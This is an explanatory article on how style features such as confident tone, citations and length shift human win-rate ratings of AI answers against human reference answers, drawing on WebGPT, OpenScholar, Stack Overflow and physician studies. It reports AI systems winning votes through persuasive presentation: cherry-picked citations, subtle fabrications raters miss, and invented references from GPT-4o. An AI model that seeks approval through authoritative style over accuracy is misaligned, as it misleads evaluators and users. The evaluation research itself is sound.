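# How confident tone and citations affect human ratings of AI answers against reference answers

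## What a win rate against a reference answer measures

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer an AI system's answer to another answer to the same question. Developers use it when no answer key exists. For example, a reply to "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" can't be marked against a single correct wording, but most readers can say which of two replies they prefer. When every system tested is compared with the same answer, that answer is called a reference answer, and it was usually written by a person. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used the highest-voted replies from a Reddit forum as reference answers for a version of the language model GPT-3 that could browse the web. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used work completed by professionals in 44 occupations.

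A win rate above 50% sometimes means that the system answers better than people do, as readers tend to assume. But raters also see how an answer is presented, and a confident tone and numbered sources may win votes that the content alone would not. How much this can change the win rate depends on what a vote records and how the evaluator combines the votes.

### A single vote

In a preference comparison, a rater reads a question and two answers, then picks the answer they prefer or, in some comparisons, can call a tie. Suppose the system wrote "Bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator because its starch recrystallises more quickly at low temperatures [1]", and the reference answer is "Pretty sure it's the starch, which hardens quicker in the cold." Both make the same correct claim, but they differ in assertiveness, which is how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are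 true. "Pretty sure" is a hedge, a phrase that expresses uncertainty. The system's answer also has an inline citation, a marker in the text that points to a source.

Tone, citations, length and formatting are style features, aspects of an answer's presentation that can change while its claims stay the same. The rater sees the claims and the style together, then picks one answer without recording why she preferred it.

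Evaluators usually try to keep raters from knowing or guessing which answer came from which source. This practice, called blinding, is meant to stop raters from voting on their opinion of AI. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the researchers randomised which answer appeared as A and which as B, hid the names of the methods, and withheld the key until the raters had finished. Hiding the names may not be enough, because the writing style can reveal the source. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own comparisons, where OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Bracketed citation numbers can also identify the AI answer when the other answer is a forum post.

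Even perfect blinding would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a rater who doesn't know which answer came from a machine still sees that one sounds confident and includes citations.

### From votes to a rate

The evaluator then has to decide what to do with ties. With *W* wins, *T* ties and *N* comparisons in all, a common rule gives each side half a win for a tie:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

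Nakano and colleagues count ties this way, as do *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following evaluation, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* instead leaves ties out of the win rate and reports them separately. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) counts a tie with the expert's work as a full success, and Patwardhan and colleagues likewise report the share of AI work that experts judged as good as the human's or better. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI agents by task scores, without raters, credits a tie to neither side.

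The choice matters more than it may seem to. Take 100 invented comparisons with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses:

| Rule for ties | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Half a win to each side | 55% |
| Left out | 57% |
| A full win for the system | 70% |
| A win for neither side | 40% |

The treatment of ties also changes which score means that two sources are equally good. If two equally good sources tie in 30 cases out of 100 and split the rest evenly, each scores 50% under either of the first two rules, 65% if a tie counts as a win, and 35% if it counts as a loss. So a system with a "win or tie" rate just under 50% loses more often than it wins. The percentages below count a tie as half a win.

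Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate more formally, as an average of preference probabilities:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,P(\text{rater prefers } y \text{ to } y_0 \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* is an answer from the system and *y*₀ is an answer from the fixed opponent, called the anchor. The evaluator chooses the questions, the system and the anchor, but does not directly control the probability inside the brackets. In practice, that depends on who the raters are, what instructions they have and whether they have time to open a source. A 55% win rate therefore describes how the system did on these questions, against these reference answers, with these raters. Weak reference answers raise the figure, just as good system answers do.

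Zhang and Ranganath also prove that any score that respects both the preferences and how often each question and answer occurs must be a win rate, or a variant that applies some increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. This strongly supports using the win rate to summarize preferences, but it doesn't show whether those preferences follow accuracy. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected public votes on AI systems with web search, and they state that they do not treat the preferred answer as the objectively correct one.

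### Why a rater might prefer the cited answer

If the rater picks the bread answer with the "[1]", it may be because that answer is more accurate. A system that looks things up before it writes may get the chemistry right where someone replying on a forum blames dry air. The citation is then a by-product of the research that made the answer better.

A rater may instead have used the citation to check the claim. Nakano and colleagues built their evaluation on this use of citations. They argue that it is very hard to judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, since claims can be technical, subjective or vague, but much easier to judge how well a given set of sources supports it. An evaluator can also define the easier task unambiguously, so raters agree more often. Citations make checking easier for users too, when they follow up the sources.

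An answer may also win because it looks credible to a rater who never opened its source. That rater would have voted the same way if the citation had been irrelevant, meaning that its source neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Nakano and colleagues saw this danger in their own system, writing that its answers "appear more authoritative, partly because of the use of citations". Miroyan and colleagues describe the same problem as a gap between perceived and actual credibility.

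Style bias is the part of a style feature's effect on ratings that its real value to the reader does not justify. A preference for cited answers is therefore not evidence of bias by itself, since citations may be useful to the reader. Showing that citations fool raters takes much more evidence than showing that raters like them.

The distinction is not always sharp. A rater who doesn't open a source still gets some value from being able to, and if sources usually support the claims they are cited for, the citation marker alone gives her some reason to trust the claim. Nakano and colleagues point out that their procedure rewards a system for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references do not fairly reflect the evidence. A rater who opens a source may therefore find that it supports the claim and still be misled about the question.

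Tone can also affect ratings either for good reasons or through style bias. A writer may sound definite because she knows the answer, and a definite answer is easier to act on. When the matter is uncertain, a hedge is useful because the reader then knows to look further. Style bias occurs when a rater prefers a confident mistake to an honest "I am not sure", or chooses between two equally well-founded claims by how confident they sound.

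How much of this counts as error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that wants to know which answers its customers will pick can use the win rate as it is, because the same bias will affect their choices. Someone who wants to know which answers serve readers better has to correct for the bias. Someone who wants to measure only accuracy also has to exclude the value of being able to check an answer, which is real but separate from whether the answer is right.

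### The Bradley–Terry model and a term for style

To put sizes on these effects, evaluators use a model that turns preferences into differences of strength. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor *i* has a positive rating π*ᵢ*, and its chance of winning is its share of the two ratings:

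$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

If *s* is the logarithm of π, the same model reads

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \text{sigmoid}(s_A - s_B), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The model sets the log-odds equal to the difference in strength. A difference of 0 gives a 50% probability of winning, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%.

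The Bradley–Terry model makes a fairly strict assumption about raters. If they prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the odds have to multiply, so they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath give this example and note that real preferences may not follow the rule. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the sigmoid with a curve from the normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the two models usually fit data almost identically, so the choice between them hardly matters for a rough estimate of how much style can change a win rate.

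Adding style takes one more term:

$$\text{log-odds that the system wins} = \text{quality difference} + b \times \text{style difference}$$

The style difference might be 1 when the system's answer has citations and the reference answer has none, and 0 when both have them or neither does. The coefficient *b* is then the amount by which citations shift the log-odds when quality is equal. For *b* to measure bias alone, "quality" has to cover everything of real value to the reader, including the chance to check a source. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate terms of this kind from votes. Estimating *b* is difficult, in part because a style feature may be correlated with quality. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) point out in *What Wins a Vote?* that a longer answer may also be more complete.

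### How a style shift changes the result

All the numbers from here on are invented to illustrate the size of the effect. If a system is exactly as good as the reference answers, but its citations raise its log-odds of winning by 0.4, its win rate is sigmoid(0.4), or 60%. If a confident tone adds another 0.4 and the two effects sum, the win rate rises to sigmoid(0.8), or 69%, even though the answers are no more accurate or useful.

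A shift in the log-odds can reverse the result for a system that is slightly worse than its reference answers. Suppose the system would win 45% of comparisons on quality alone, which gives it odds of 45 to 55, or 0.82. A shift of 0.4 in the log-odds multiplies those odds by about 1.49, raising them to 1.22. That is a win rate of 55%, so raters appear to prefer the system.

A larger sample would not expose the mistake. If a system wins 55% of 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 58%, so by the usual standard the system has beaten the reference. But the interval accounts only for random variation in which questions and raters were sampled, not for a preference that biases every vote in the same direction.

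| Win rate on quality alone | Style shift −0.8 | Style shift −0.4 | Style shift +0.4 | Style shift +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27% | 35% | 55% | 65% |
| 50% | 31% | 40% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 35% | 45% | 65% | 73% |
| 70% | 51% | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 93% | 95% |

The columns with negative shifts show a system at a style disadvantage. It may hedge where the reference answers are blunt, or omit citations where they include them. A shift of −0.4 lowers a deserved win rate of 55% to 45%, so even a careful evaluator would conclude that the system falls short of the human standard when it exceeds it. The direction of the error depends on which side's presentation is more persuasive, so a style effect doesn't justify lowering every published win rate. An evaluator who strips the citations from a system's answers to make the comparison fair may turn an advantage into a disadvantage.

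The same shift also changes the win rate more in a close contest. A shift of 0.4 adds ten percentage points at 50% but only three at 90%. This affects the average, because a system is rarely equally good on every question. Suppose that, on quality alone, a system would win 90% of comparisons on half the questions and 10% on the other half, for an overall rate of 50%. A shift of 0.4 raises those rates to 93% and 14%, so the average rises to about 54%, not the 60% that the simple calculation gives. Style bias distorts win rates most when the two answers are nearly equal on each question, which is also when evaluators most want to know which system is better.

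A win rate combines the effects of quality and style in one number. A 60% win rate could come from a style shift of 0.4 with no advantage in quality, or from a quality advantage of 0.4 with no style shift. If the system cites sources in every answer and the reference answers never do, each vote reflects the same sum of quality and style, and more votes of the same kind only make the estimate of that sum more precise.

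## Studies that compared AI answers with human-written references

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues compared answers from their system, WebGPT, with answers from Reddit. WebGPT cited its sources and the Reddit answers seldom did, so they removed WebGPT's citations before raters saw the answers. WebGPT's win rate was 69%. In another comparison, where people had written the reference answers using the same browser as the model, its win rate was 56%. Nakano and colleagues gave four reasons for trusting the Reddit comparison less.

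### WebGPT's two evaluations

WebGPT uses a text-only browser to search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages. The software stores each quoted passage with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model writes a paragraph-length answer from the question and the stored passages, citing them with bracketed numbers. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations.

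Contractors answered about 6,000 questions themselves in the browser, and the model learned to imitate these demonstrations. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how raters will judge an answer and its sources. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

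In the first evaluation, the contractors wrote the reference answers to questions held back from training. Both sets of answers cited sources. Raters read each answer with its sources, judged whether the sources were trustworthy, marked how well each claim was supported, and then gave an overall verdict. They could usually skip the intermediate steps, but a comparison still took about ten minutes on average. The instructions put unsupported claims first among the things to consider. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge, and raters did not have to research it themselves. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time.

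Nakano and colleagues consider this comparison fair because both sides wrote in similar styles and the contractors had followed much the same criteria as the raters. But WebGPT's reward model was trained on votes cast under the same procedure, and it chose from 64 answers the one it predicted such raters would prefer. This selection favoured whatever won votes, which could include confident phrasing and rows of citations as well as accuracy. The researchers write that one would not expect a model to be preferred more than 50% of the time by imitation alone, though it might be if it were more consistent than the people it imitates. Part of WebGPT's lead therefore probably came from the raters' feedback, including any biases in it.

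The second evaluation compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question. The researchers worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want, and that citations would reveal which answer was WebGPT's. So they removed the citations and sources from its answers and hired new contractors who did not know the detailed instructions. They asked these contractors which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who had asked. The contractors were told to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious, and not to open links. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

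Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% figure than on the higher 69%. One reason is that people have trouble checking an answer without its sources, and often need expertise even with a search engine. Removing the citations made the two answers look more alike, but it also took away the raters' easiest way of judging one of them. Another reason is that short instructions leave it unclear what criteria a rater used.

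The blinding was also incomplete. Even without citations, WebGPT's answers read differently from Reddit posts, so a rater could guess which was which or prefer one style. Some Reddit answers still contained links, which raters could not open and had to ignore, and this may have lowered their opinion of those answers.

Their remaining reason concerns the Reddit answers. People use this forum to get original, simplified explanations, but the researchers did not want to judge answers on those qualities. Many questions also get only a few low-effort replies, so even the highest-voted one may be poor.

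### Why the 13-point gap does not measure style bias

The raters who preferred WebGPT's answers to Reddit's 69% of the time never saw its citations, so the citations can't have directly produced the gap between that figure and 56%. In log-odds, the gap is 0.56 (0.80 minus 0.24). This is within the range of the invented style shifts in the previous section, but it doesn't show that style added that amount.

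Weaker reference answers could explain the whole gap. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and nothing else changed, the two figures imply that the contractors' answers would beat the Reddit answers about 64% of the time. That is plausible, because the contractors were paid to research their answers and spent about 15 minutes on each.

However, the raters, their instructions and the citations all changed along with the reference answers, and these changes may have had opposite effects. Suppose the Reddit answers were weaker by 0.9 and removing its citations hurt WebGPT by 0.34. The gap would be 0.56, the same as if the Reddit answers were weaker by only 0.2 and the new raters' liking for polished prose helped WebGPT by 0.36. Both cases fit the two win rates equally well, but the Reddit comparison understates WebGPT's quality in the first and overstates it in the second.

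Neither evaluation tested how much citations lead readers to trust wrong answers by making them seem authoritative. Nakano and colleagues linked this danger to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too readily on automated systems. They expected it to matter most on questions unlike those in WebGPT's training, where the model can make more mistakes than people do.

The WebGPT paper gives an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3, with a prompt meant to make it helpful, replied that it had no comment, as it did to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, sometimes quoting from highly unreliable sources. The researchers chose this example to illustrate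 a failure, and WebGPT was truthful more often than GPT-3 overall. But they also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, so a preference vote does not reliably catch confident mistakes.

### An earlier system that lost to Reddit

An earlier system did much worse against answers from the same forum. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a model that retrieved passages from Wikipedia and wrote answers to ELI5 questions. Raters preferred its answers to the Reddit answers in 14% of comparisons and called a tie in 18%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 23%, which Nakano and colleagues cite beside their own system's 69%.

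Differences in style do not easily explain why raters preferred the human-written answers. The model was trained on Reddit answers and imitated them closely. Its answer to "Why are almost all boats white?" included a line beginning "Edit: I forgot to mention", as Reddit users write when they add to a post. Raters told Krishna and colleagues that the two answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

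The rise from 23% to 69% is a shift of 2.0 in log-odds, and better content presumably accounts for much of it. But the two studies differ in more than the system. Krishna and colleagues used the longest Reddit answer as the reference, rather than the highest-voted one. Their raters were volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, who could consult Wikipedia and spent about two minutes on each pair. Many were unfamiliar with the topics, and they said experts would judge the facts better.

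*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that both studies used non-expert raters and collected only one rating per comparison. A single rating may reflect a real difference between two answers or one person's taste. Nakano and colleagues gave the same set of about 100 tasks to all the contractors who used the detailed procedure. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, where a tie against a clear preference counted as half an agreement.

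Krishna and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they replaced the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs and asked raters to compare the resulting answers with the originals. Raters preferred the originals 40% of the time and the answers written from random paragraphs 33% of the time, and 27% of comparisons were ties. When the model chose words more randomly, raters preferred the answers from random paragraphs slightly more often. The model evidently made little use of the passages it retrieved, so citing them would have made its answers look better researched than they were.

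### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) separately checked whether each AI answer was correct, which the WebGPT evaluations did not do. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared its answers with the site's accepted human answers and with documentation, and found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

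Twelve programmers, nearly all of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. Both answers had the same fonts and code formatting and appeared in random order. Participants could search the web and run the code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, and together they rated 56 pairs. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%.

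Participants identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time despite the uniform formatting. When asked how, ten of the 12 mentioned its language and seven mentioned its length. Across the 517 questions, ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or parts of words) and the human answers averaged 214.

Kabir and colleagues also counted types of words in another 2,000 pairs of answers. ChatGPT scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential language and used 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps". It did not use significantly more words that express certainty, such as "always", so its confident tone seems to have come partly from using fewer hedges. Human answers also warned more often about the side effects of a solution, so ChatGPT's more confident answers may have left out information that a programmer needed.

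Participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. When the researchers asked why, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and readable solutions had made them believe it. Six blamed a lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relation between participants' familiarity with a topic and the errors they missed.

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were incorrect. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so even a random choice among its answers would have been wrong about 63% of the time. Because the 77% is based on so few choices, the difference is weak evidence that good writing made errors attractive. Participants did notice errors on the whole, since they gave the human answers an average of 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2.

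These results describe a model from 2023. The researchers also gave its successor, GPT-4, 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, and it answered six correctly. The study is still a useful example of more confident and polished answers losing the comparison, apparently because they were often wrong and raters could check them.

### Chatbots and physicians

Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's replies to 195 patient questions from Reddit with physicians' replies, which served as the reference answers. According to the review *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, licensed healthcare professionals preferred ChatGPT's replies in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated them higher for both quality and empathy.

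*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports a replication with a large sample of online participants and compares in detail the style of the chatbot's replies with the human-written ones. The chatbot's replies were more structured, and they more often acknowledged the patient's feelings, praised the patient for seeking help and encouraged follow-up. Besides having this more appealing style, they contained more biomedical information.

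The chatbot was also less directive than the physicians. On Stack Overflow, a confident tone was the most obvious feature of ChatGPT's style that may have helped it, but here raters preferred its answers when their tone was gentler than the physicians'. AI answers can therefore have a style advantage without being more assertive than human ones, and the same model can differ from human writers in one way on a programming site and in another on a medical forum.

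Participants in the replication were also told who had written a reply, sometimes falsely. They rated replies they believed to be a physician's as more empathic than those they believed to be a chatbot's, regardless of who had actually written them. Chatbot replies attributed to a physician received the highest ratings. Poor blinding can therefore lower an AI system's ratings even when its style raises them. In the Stack Overflow study, participants usually recognised ChatGPT's answers and may have rated them lower for that reason.

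Some researchers have tried to remove clues to who wrote each answer. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a German study of 100 patient questions, researchers asked GPT-4 to write as if it were a physician and deleted phrases that identified the writer, such as "I am an online chatbot". This removes the most obvious clues, but differences in length, warmth and structure can remain.

Physicians did better than ChatGPT when the questions were harder. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares their answers to complex questions about drug treatment from healthcare professionals. Evaluators rated the information in ChatGPT's answers markedly lower in quality, and found factual errors in three to eight times as many of its answers as of the physicians'. The study suggests that ChatGPT may cope with lay questions but struggle with professional ones. If so, a high win rate on patients' Reddit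 questions is weak evidence of how well it would answer physicians' questions.

More recent work has raters judge separate qualities of an answer, which reveals differences that a single preference vote would hide. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports ratings on ten criteria for answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and for Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians. The Reddit replies drew significantly more negative ratings on every criterion except referencing. Raters marked referencing "not applicable" in more than 30% of cases, so they apparently did not expect sources for many of these questions. Gemini satisfied raters more than 90% of the time on nine criteria. GPT-5 did so on seven, falling short on recognition of uncertainty, empathy and referencing.

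*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) compares the emotional content, reading level and medical disclaimers of replies by physicians, ChatGPT and Gemini to 100 questions from a telehealth website.

### OpenScholar and expert-written answers

In the cases so far, the reference answers usually came from busy people writing for free. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) used much stronger ones. The OpenScholar system answers scientific questions by searching 45 million papers and citing passages from them. For its human evaluation, 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote questions and answers in computer science, physics and biomedicine, spending an average of about an hour on each answer.

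Sixteen experts, including those 12, compared 108 of these answers with the output of three systems, and none of them rated answers to their own questions. They scored both answers for organisation, coverage and relevance, then chose one or called a tie. Each comparison took about five minutes.

| System | Win | Tie | Loss | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a search tool | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 39% |
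| OpenScholar with a small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 57% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 73% |

Asai and colleagues report the first column, the system's win rate, as their main result, so ties don't count in the system's favor. The small model won clearly more often than it lost, though its 51% win rate may make it look only level with the experts.

Length was the style difference that most concerned the researchers. The answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the experts' answers, and those from the small model were 2.0 times as long. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the first system's answers to 50 questions to an average of 333 words, close to the human average. Experts preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, and the researchers concluded that length alone did not explain the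 system's success.

The comparable figure for the full answers is 77%, so shortening appears to have had almost no effect. But with 50 questions, the margin of error on the 75% is about 12 percentage points either way. The 75% also combines wins and ties. If it consisted of 70% wins and 5% ties, counting each tie as half a win would give a win rate of 72.5%. With 50% wins and 25% ties, the rate would be 62.5%, a substantial fall. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the system's lead, but it could have had a moderate effect.

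Summarising also removes some details and rewords the rest, so raters were judging answers that differed in content as well as length. In their comments, raters often asked for more detail in both the shortened answers and the human ones, which suggests that some of the extra length had been useful to them.

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced in February that the journal version had appeared in *Nature*. A press release from Nature Asia (2026) again puts OpenScholar ahead of the experts about 50% to 70% of the time. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* cites figures from the journal article showing that answers from the two versions of the system averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the human answers. One version's answers were on average 3.4 times as long as the references, a wider gap than any in the preprint.

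Both OpenScholar and the experts provided citations, so the presence of citations alone did not distinguish their answers. Asai and colleagues also examined 59 of the raters' explanations for their choices. Of these, 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and 9% citations. Some raters complained that the papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or less relevant than more representative work, so they had considered which papers it cited as well as how many. But raters could only report the influences they were aware of.

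In separate tests, 79% of the papers that plain GPT-4o cited in computer science and 95% of those it cited in biomedicine did not exist. Yet the experts preferred its answers or called a tie in 46% of comparisons, and scored them higher for organisation than those from either version of OpenScholar. The experts may have noticed the invented papers and liked the answers anyway, or they may not have looked, since checking every source in two long answers would be hard in five minutes.

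Adding OpenScholar's search and revision steps to GPT-4o raised its win rate from 39% to 73%. The same model wrote the text in both cases, so its tone may not have changed much. But the answers gained both coverage and real sources, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the citations alone.

### GDPval and professional work

Patwardhan and colleagues extended this kind of comparison from answers to finished pieces of work. For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own jobs, and experts compared the professionals' work with that of AI systems. The researchers concluded in 2025 that the best models were approaching industry experts in quality and that performance had improved roughly linearly over time. Ties counted as successes, so the best models were further from parity than "approaching" suggests.

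Telltale mannerisms weaken the blinding, and this setting also makes it harder to decide what counts as mere style. A client may reasonably pay more for a well-laid-out report, so part of an advantage in presentation has real value.

The upward trend is ambiguous in the same way. The human work stays fixed while the models change, so a later model may score higher because it reasons better, presents its work better, or both. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort, more context about the task and better supporting software all raised scores, and any of these could improve both a document's substance and its presentation. They also released 220 of the tasks with an automated grading service. An automated judge makes repeated testing cheaper, but the scores then reflect its stylistic biases instead of the experts'.

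### None of these studies varied style alone

The human and AI answers in these studies differ in author, content and style at once. A few of the researchers changed one thing while keeping others fixed, but none changed only the tone or only the citations. Krishna and colleagues changed the passages the model worked from. Asai and colleagues changed the length, and some of the content with it. The replication of the physician study kept the text the same and changed only the name of its supposed author.

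As a result, we don't even know whether a confident tone raises or lowers ratings. Raters preferred Stack Overflow answers to ChatGPT's more confident ones, but preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' more directive ones. Three explanations fit both results. Raters may dislike a definitive tone. Tone may have made no difference, with raters choosing the more accurate answers on Stack Overflow and the more informative ones on the medical forum. Or a confident tone may have helped whichever side used it, but not enough to make up for weaker content.

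Asking raters for their reasons also does not establish whether the writing or the argument persuaded them, because a rater swayed by good writing may sincerely report that she chose the better argument. The programmers who accepted a wrong answer from ChatGPT, for example, often said that its explanation was logical.

The researchers showed raters WebGPT's answers only with the citations removed, so nobody knows how well WebGPT would have done against Reddit with citations. To measure their effect on its win rate, the researchers would have needed to show other raters the same answers with citations, against the same Reddit answers and under the same instructions.

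## Why raters may rely on tone and citations

Psychologists studied how confidence and credentials persuade people long before chatbots existed. Their theories suggest which raters will rely on tone and citations, and when.

### Checking takes more effort than reading

A rater can tell at a glance that an answer sounds confident and has citations, but checking its claims takes much longer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) argues that annotators look for shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge a text by its fluency than by its accuracy.

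In a study of what overall ratings reflect, one group of crowdworkers rated summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing the request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

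These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a refusal is useless to the reader, while a text with one wrong fact may still help. Better evidence comes from texts that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors and contradictions in these texts, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a text less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of a text and then find more errors if they dislike it. If so, asking raters to score accuracy separately won't stop style from affecting the accuracy score.

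If raters rely on style mainly because checking claims takes effort, style should affect ratings most when answers are long and technical and time is short. It should affect them least when a rater can check a claim in seconds, for example by running a line of code.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

A confident tone may also change what a rater believes about the facts. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) describes a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning his confidence roughly matched how often he was right, and the other was overconfident.

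*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes a comparison between a moderate financial adviser and an overconfident one. Both predicted the same direction for each of 24 stocks and were right about 18 of them, but the overconfident adviser gave probabilities 15 percentage points higher, such as 80% where the moderate one gave 65%. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. In the third experiment, his confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought he had made.

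Price and Stone also suggest that students may have preferred the overconfident adviser because his judgements were easier to tell apart. Another possible reason is that he could look more accurate to someone who judged the advisers stock by stock. Suppose, for simplicity, that the moderate adviser always says 75%, the overconfident one always says 90%, and both are right about 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser's figure is closer to the outcome for those 18 stocks. The moderate adviser's is closer for the other six, and by a wider margin, so his average squared error is lower (0.19 against 0.21). A student who counted the stocks on which each adviser was closer would therefore have had some reason to prefer the overconfident one, but this doesn't readily explain why students credited him with more correct predictions.

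If raters use the confidence heuristic, they should judge a definite answer more accurate than a hedged one that makes the same claims. They should also miss more errors in it, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did in assertive text. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers can also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more between predictions. Reflective raters might therefore score an answer that hedges only its doubtful claims higher than one that sounds certain throughout.

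### Judging the argument or judging the source

Dual-process theories of persuasion hold that people sometimes evaluate an argument carefully and sometimes rely on simple cues, such as who is making it. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) argues that a rule such as "experts are usually right" saves effort but leads to more mistakes, and so expects people to use it when little depends on their opinion.

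Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this idea on 145 undergraduates. Each heard a recorded argument that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The researchers told some students that the change might come the next year, and others that it would come in ten years, after they had left. The recording gave either strong arguments, including statistics, or weak ones that relied more on quotations and personal opinion. The researchers attributed it to either a local high school class or a commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

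The quality of the arguments mattered more to students whom the exam might affect, while the author's expertise made a significant difference only to students whom the exam would not affect. The expertise pattern barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar one with magazine advertisements in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Celebrity endorsers influenced students more when the students had little involvement with the product. The wider evidence is less consistent. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes "somewhat unstable results" from studies of whether a personal stake leads people to weigh arguments without bias.

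Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and never act on the advice. If these theories are right, tone and citations should influence them more than they influence people who asked the question themselves and need the answer. Tone and citations should also have more influence on raters who lack expertise, because someone who can't follow the chemistry of stale bread has little else to judge by. Kabir and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect of expertise among the programmers they studied, but they had only 12 participants.

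Even a motivated rater can respond to a cue. In one of Chaiken's experiments, students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two. Petty and colleagues objected that students could have noticed the number of arguments without thinking about any of them. Similarly, a conscientious rater might count an answer's citations without opening them.

Good content can also make a source look authoritative. In the exam study, strong arguments raised the speaker's perceived qualifications by 2.7 points on an 11-point scale, while his stated credentials raised them by 1.1.

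### Why an unopened citation can reassure

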